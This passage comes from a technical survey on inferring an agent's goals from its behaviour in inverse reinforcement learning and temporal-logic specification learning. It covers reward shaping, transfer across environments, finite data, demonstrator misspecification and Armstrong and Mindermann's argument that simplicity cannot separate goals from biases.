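All three rewards lead to the same behaviour at the usual 10 per cent risk of a spill, although one discourages spills and another encourages them. The behaviour differs only if someone waxes the floor and the risk rises to 50 per cent. An observer who had settled on the last row would then expect the robot to move about as much as possible. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any state and action whose transition probabilities have changed, the old behaviour puts essentially no limit on the average reward in the new environment. They note that this result depends on letting the reward vary with the outcome. Requiring the reward to depend only on the state and action would rule out the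 first and last rows.

A change in the discount factor also causes problems. If $\gamma$ rises to 0.99 and the shaped reward stays the same, entering the kitchen still adds 4.5, but leaving one step later subtracts 4.95, so each short visit has a net effect of −0.45. With a potential of 100 instead of 5, the net effect would be −9. Potentials can be arbitrarily large, so even a tiny change in $\gamma$ can make this effect outweigh the real reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that after any change in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, two rewards that fitted the old behaviour equally well can be as far apart as the paper's distance measure allows. For the discount factor, this result requires that the agent's actions have some effect. This is a worst case, and an algorithm that preferred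 small rewards would not choose a potential of 100.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) confirms earlier results in a more general setting, with continuous states and actions. It shows that, with a fixed start and fixed transition probabilities, behaviour determines the reward up to potential shaping and changes in situations that the agent never meets. As *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains, rewards that differ only in these ways generate data with the same distribution, so no method can distinguish them using the data alone.

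The lecture note describes conventions that make the inferred reward unique. For example, an observer could declare that waiting is worth 0 in every state. This selects one reward from those that fit, but it adds no evidence, and it may give bad predictions elsewhere if waiting is actually worth less than 0. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses prior assumptions about the reward's structure, namely sparsity and low rank.

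### A corridor where the exit is also the charger

Potential shaping has no counterpart for formulas, since a formula is only true or false of a trace. But two formulas can still be impossible to tell apart in a given environment. Suppose a robot walks down a corridor and stops in the last cell, which is both the exit and a charger. F *exit* and F *charger* are true of exactly the same traces in this corridor, and they have the same length. A method that scores formulas by fit and length will therefore score them equally, however many runs it is given.

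The observer needs a building that separates the two propositions. Suppose the exit and the charger are now at opposite ends, the robot starts somewhere between them, and it takes the shortest route that satisfies its goal:

| Goal | Original corridor | Exit is nearer | Charger is nearer |
|---|---|---|---|
| F *exit* | last cell | exit | exit |
| F *charger* | last cell | charger | charger |
| F *exit* ∧ F *charger* | last cell | exit, then charger | charger, then exit |
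| F(*exit* ∨ *charger*) | last cell | exit | charger |

If the exit is nearer than the charger and the robot stops at the exit, its goal may be to reach the exit specifically or to reach either place. If the charger is nearer and the robot still goes to the exit, that single run rules out every candidate goal except F *exit*. An observer who suspects that the goal is the exit should therefore put the charger closer.

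Kasenberg and Scheutz's cleaning robot never had to choose between ways of cleaning, because it could clean only by vacuuming. Shehab and colleagues' policy-equivalent reward machines are likewise equivalent only in a given MDP.

### What more environments can settle

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) call an ambiguity about the reward experimental if observing the agent in other environments can remove it. No experiment can remove representational ambiguity, such as whether the reward has been doubled, but this kind doesn't matter. If the observer can choose any environment, their algorithm identifies a reward on $d$ states to within $\varepsilon$ using $O(\log(d/\varepsilon))$ environments. Few observers have that much freedom, so Amin and Singh also give a greedy method for choosing from a restricted set of environments, which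 looks for the one that will rule out the most remaining rewards.

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) considers agents that maximise a mixture of reward and randomness. It shows that observing such an agent in two environments with different transition probabilities or discount factors is typically enough to determine its reward up to an additive constant. Each environment leaves one unknown potential per state, so there are $2|S|$ unknowns. The reward for every state and action must be the same in both environments, which gives $|S||A|$ equations. With ten states and four actions, there are 40 equations for 20 unknowns. In the kitchen example, a potential that doesn't affect behaviour at $\gamma = 0.9$ changes the value of a visit at $\gamma = 0.99$, which is why the reward fails to transfer and also why the second environment is informative.

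The environments have to differ enough. If they are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the reward.

*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends this to any number of experts who share a reward but face different transition probabilities. Under the paper's conditions, the observer recovers the reward up to a constant and can use it to train optimal policies in other environments. The paper also proves that identification can fail when some variables are exogenous, meaning the agent cannot influence them. For example, a reward for sunny weather would not affect a robot's behaviour in any building, because the robot cannot change the weather.

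Full identification isn't always necessary. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a 2022 proof that a learned reward will transfer if the transition matrices of the observed environments are linearly independent, even if the reward remains ambiguous. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also addresses new tasks, whereas most earlier work focused on mimicking behaviour in the environments already seen.

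If other agents are present, their policies are part of the environment, and the observer may need to see those policies vary as well. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) studies how to infer a reward that approximately predicts a follower's best responses to a leader, which is easier than finding the exact reward. The paper shows that observing one fixed pair of policies can provide too little information even for this.

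### What finite data add

Most of these theorems assume that the observer knows the agent's policy exactly. In practice the observer estimates it from a sample, and a small error in the policy can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational agent with $\beta = 1$ chooses between left and right. It goes left with probability 0.505 if left is worth 0.02 more than right, and with probability 0.495 if left is worth 0.02 less. These preferences are opposite, but the observer needs about 10,000 choices before the expected frequencies are two standard errors apart.

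Skalse and Abate prove that in any model where the policy depends continuously on the reward, some rewards at the maximum distance from each other produce almost identical policies. They add that their proof relies on rewards very close to zero, which real agents are unlikely to have.

Finite data cause the most trouble for formulas when a rule applies rarely. Suppose a robot must leave the building whenever the fire alarm rings, and the alarm rings in one run out of 200. The observer will see no alarm in 100 runs with probability 0.61, and the rule G(*alarm* → F *exit*) will then be true of every trace simply because the alarm never rang. More runs would eventually include an alarm, but setting it off deliberately would be quicker.

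### Wrong assumptions about the demonstrator

An observer also needs a model of how the demonstrator's goal leads to its actions. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked how wrong this model can be before the inferred reward is wrong too, even with unlimited data. They tested whether the reward still gives the right optimal policies, and then whether it still ranks all policies correctly:

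| Assumed demonstrator | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | none | none |
| Boltzmann-rational | any, as long as the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | a wrong $\beta$ |
| Maximum causal entropy (the model Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia used) | no simple description | a wrong weight on randomness |

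The Boltzmann model is therefore the safest choice for an observer who only needs to know the best policy. But all three models fail if the observer has the wrong discount factor or transition probabilities. Suppose an agent can have a snack after one step or a meal after four, and it takes the snack. If the agent's discount factor is 0.5, it would do this even if the meal were worth up to $1/0.5^3 = 8$ times as much as the snack. An observer who assumes 0.9 will conclude that the meal is worth at most $1/0.9^3 \approx 1.37$ times as much.

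Skalse and Abate proved in 2024 that a nearly correct discount factor doesn't guarantee a nearly correct reward, although they had presumed in 2022 that it would give one. People are a harder case, because there may be no correct discount factor to find. Skalse and Abate cite extensive evidence that people's impatience doesn't follow the exponential pattern that most IRL methods assume, and that people are often sensitive to risk. They also cite experiments by Lawrence Chan and colleagues in which a wrong model of the demonstrator led to large errors in the reward, but improving the model reduced them. So the theorems are no reason to give up on better models, but they rule out a general guarantee that a good approximation will be good enough.

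### Can simplicity separate goals from mistakes?

An observer who doesn't know how the demonstrator errs could try to infer its errors and its goal together. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) argues that behaviour and a preference for simplicity are not enough to do this. The paper divides an agent into a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, a function that turns any reward into a policy and contains all the agent's biases. The observer knows the policy $\pi$ perfectly and looks for a pair $(p, R)$ with $p(R)=\pi$. Every reward belongs to some such pair, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always outputs $\pi$.

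The natural remedy is to choose the simplest pair, where complexity means the length of the shortest program that produces it. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails:

1. Applying $p$ to $R$ gives the policy, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. A few extra instructions turn the policy into a pair that fits but is useless. For example, the planner can output π regardless, with a reward of zero everywhere. Or the planner can take whichever action has the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else.
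3. These useless pairs are therefore among the simplest that fit.
4. A reasonable pair also has to describe the agent's biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair is therefore probably more complex than the useless ones.

They also point out that the policy stays the same if the reward's sign is reversed and the planner pursues the opposite of whatever reward it receives. A robot that delivers coffee perfectly may have the goal of getting coffee to the office and be competent, or it may have the goal of keeping coffee out and always choose the worst action for that goal. Both explanations predict the same behaviour in every building, so observing the robot in varied environments, which settled the corridor example, cannot tell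 them apart.

This matters to anyone who wants to help the agent achieve its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues which implies that, if the agent could have any reward function, every policy the helper could choose risks at least half of the worst possible loss.

Step 4 is the most doubtful, and they present it as a conjecture. A chess program may consist of a short search routine and the goal of checkmate, but a list of its moves for every position would be far longer than the program. The shortest description of the policy may therefore already contain the right planner and goal. The useless pairs would then be slightly longer, because they have to include that description and add something to it. This is plausible for a chess program, but in people, planning and wanting may not be so neatly separated.

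Even if the conjecture is wrong, the reversed pair is longer by only a couple of minus signs. Simplicity would favour the intended pair by a small margin that depends on the programming language, and no data could increase it. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post by one of the two authors, compares this with two physical theories that always make the same predictions. Choosing between those theories makes no practical difference, but choosing between the preferences determines whether a helper brings the coffee or pours it away.

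People routinely judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share "normative assumptions" about what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They propose looking for a small set of these assumptions to build into the observer so that it could infer preferences.

They also suggest looking inside the agent. In their example, Alice has a strong poker hand, and Bob, who has been betting confidently, can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. Alice stays in. She may want the money and think the odds favour her, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, from his confidence, that he has the tens. She acts the same way in both cases, but a program that estimates her chances from the cards differs from one that estimates them from Bob's behaviour. Looking inside helps only if the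 observer knows what the program's variables stand for, and that is much harder to work out for a brain.

### Does the argument apply to short formulas?

The argument does not apply to the methods in the earlier sections as long as they fix the planner in advance. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, for instance, assume that the demonstrator satisfies its specification at least as often as a random agent would. This assumption excludes the reversed explanation of the coffee robot. It is normative in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, because no amount of behaviour could confirm it.

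A preference for short formulas could not replace that assumption. Suppose a robot never touches lava. It may be trying to satisfy G ¬*lava*, which has three symbols, or trying to satisfy F *lava*, which has two, and always failing. An observer who considered both explanations and chose between them only by formula length would conclude that the robot is trying to touch lava.

Armstrong and Mindermann make the same point about rewards. Limiting only the reward's complexity doesn't help, because a reward of zero everywhere is as simple as possible. The zero reward's counterpart here is the formula "true", combined with a planner that follows π whatever the goal. Kasenberg and Scheutz's method rules out "true" through its comparison with random behaviour, not its preference for short formulas.

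A size limit helps exclude formulas that only restate the policy. In a large building, a formula that gives the right action for every state would be very long. But if the policy is simple, a formula that restates it is short too, as with the vacuum cleaner that turns at every wall.

The argument shows that these methods' conclusions about goals depend on assumptions about the demonstrator, but it doesn't refute the methods. Those assumptions may be safe for a robot whose planner the observer has read, but they are much less safe for a person.

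### When the right proposition is missing

Suppose a robot takes a short cut through the lobby unless the floor there is wet, and the cleaners mop it every Monday. If the observer has a proposition for Monday but none for wet floors, the data will support G(*monday* → ¬*lobby*). This rule can be true of every recorded trace, but it will give the wrong prediction as soon as the cleaners switch to Tuesdays.

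If no listed proposition happens to coincide with the wet days, the robot will look careless instead. Say the observer sees ten runs, two of them on wet days, and a random robot would take either route half the time. By the formula that Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues use, the evidence for each rule is:

$$\text{"take the short cut unless the floor is wet"}:\quad 10\ln\frac{1}{0.5}\approx 6.9 \text{ nats}$$
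$$\text{"take the short cut"}:\quad 10\left[0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.5}+0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.5}\right]\approx 1.9 \text{ nats}$$

The robot followed its rule perfectly, but the observer can express only the second rule and will treat the two detours as errors. The data would be about 150 times as probable under the true rule. A method that allows no errors would reject the second rule and might produce a longer formula that fits accidental differences between the runs.

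Rewards have the same problem. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, warns that a learned reward can reflect beliefs or constraints that the state leaves out. For example, if the state doesn't record which stations have lifts, a wheelchair user who avoids a station without one will seem to dislike the trains that stop there.

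Observing more environments can show that a rule based on a substitute such as *monday* is wrong, provided that the cleaning day varies between them, but it will not show what is missing. Adding many more propositions makes it more likely that one will fit by chance. A fact that is true or false at random would match the wet days in all ten runs with probability 1/1,024. Among 100 independent facts of this kind, the chance that at least one matches is about 9 per cent.

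Chou and colleagues' method locates regions, and Shehab and colleagues' 2026 method finds the relevant features of a state. Both learn part of the vocabulary from the data, but they still rely on what the observer records. If the recorded state contains only the robot's position, neither method can detect that the floor was wet.
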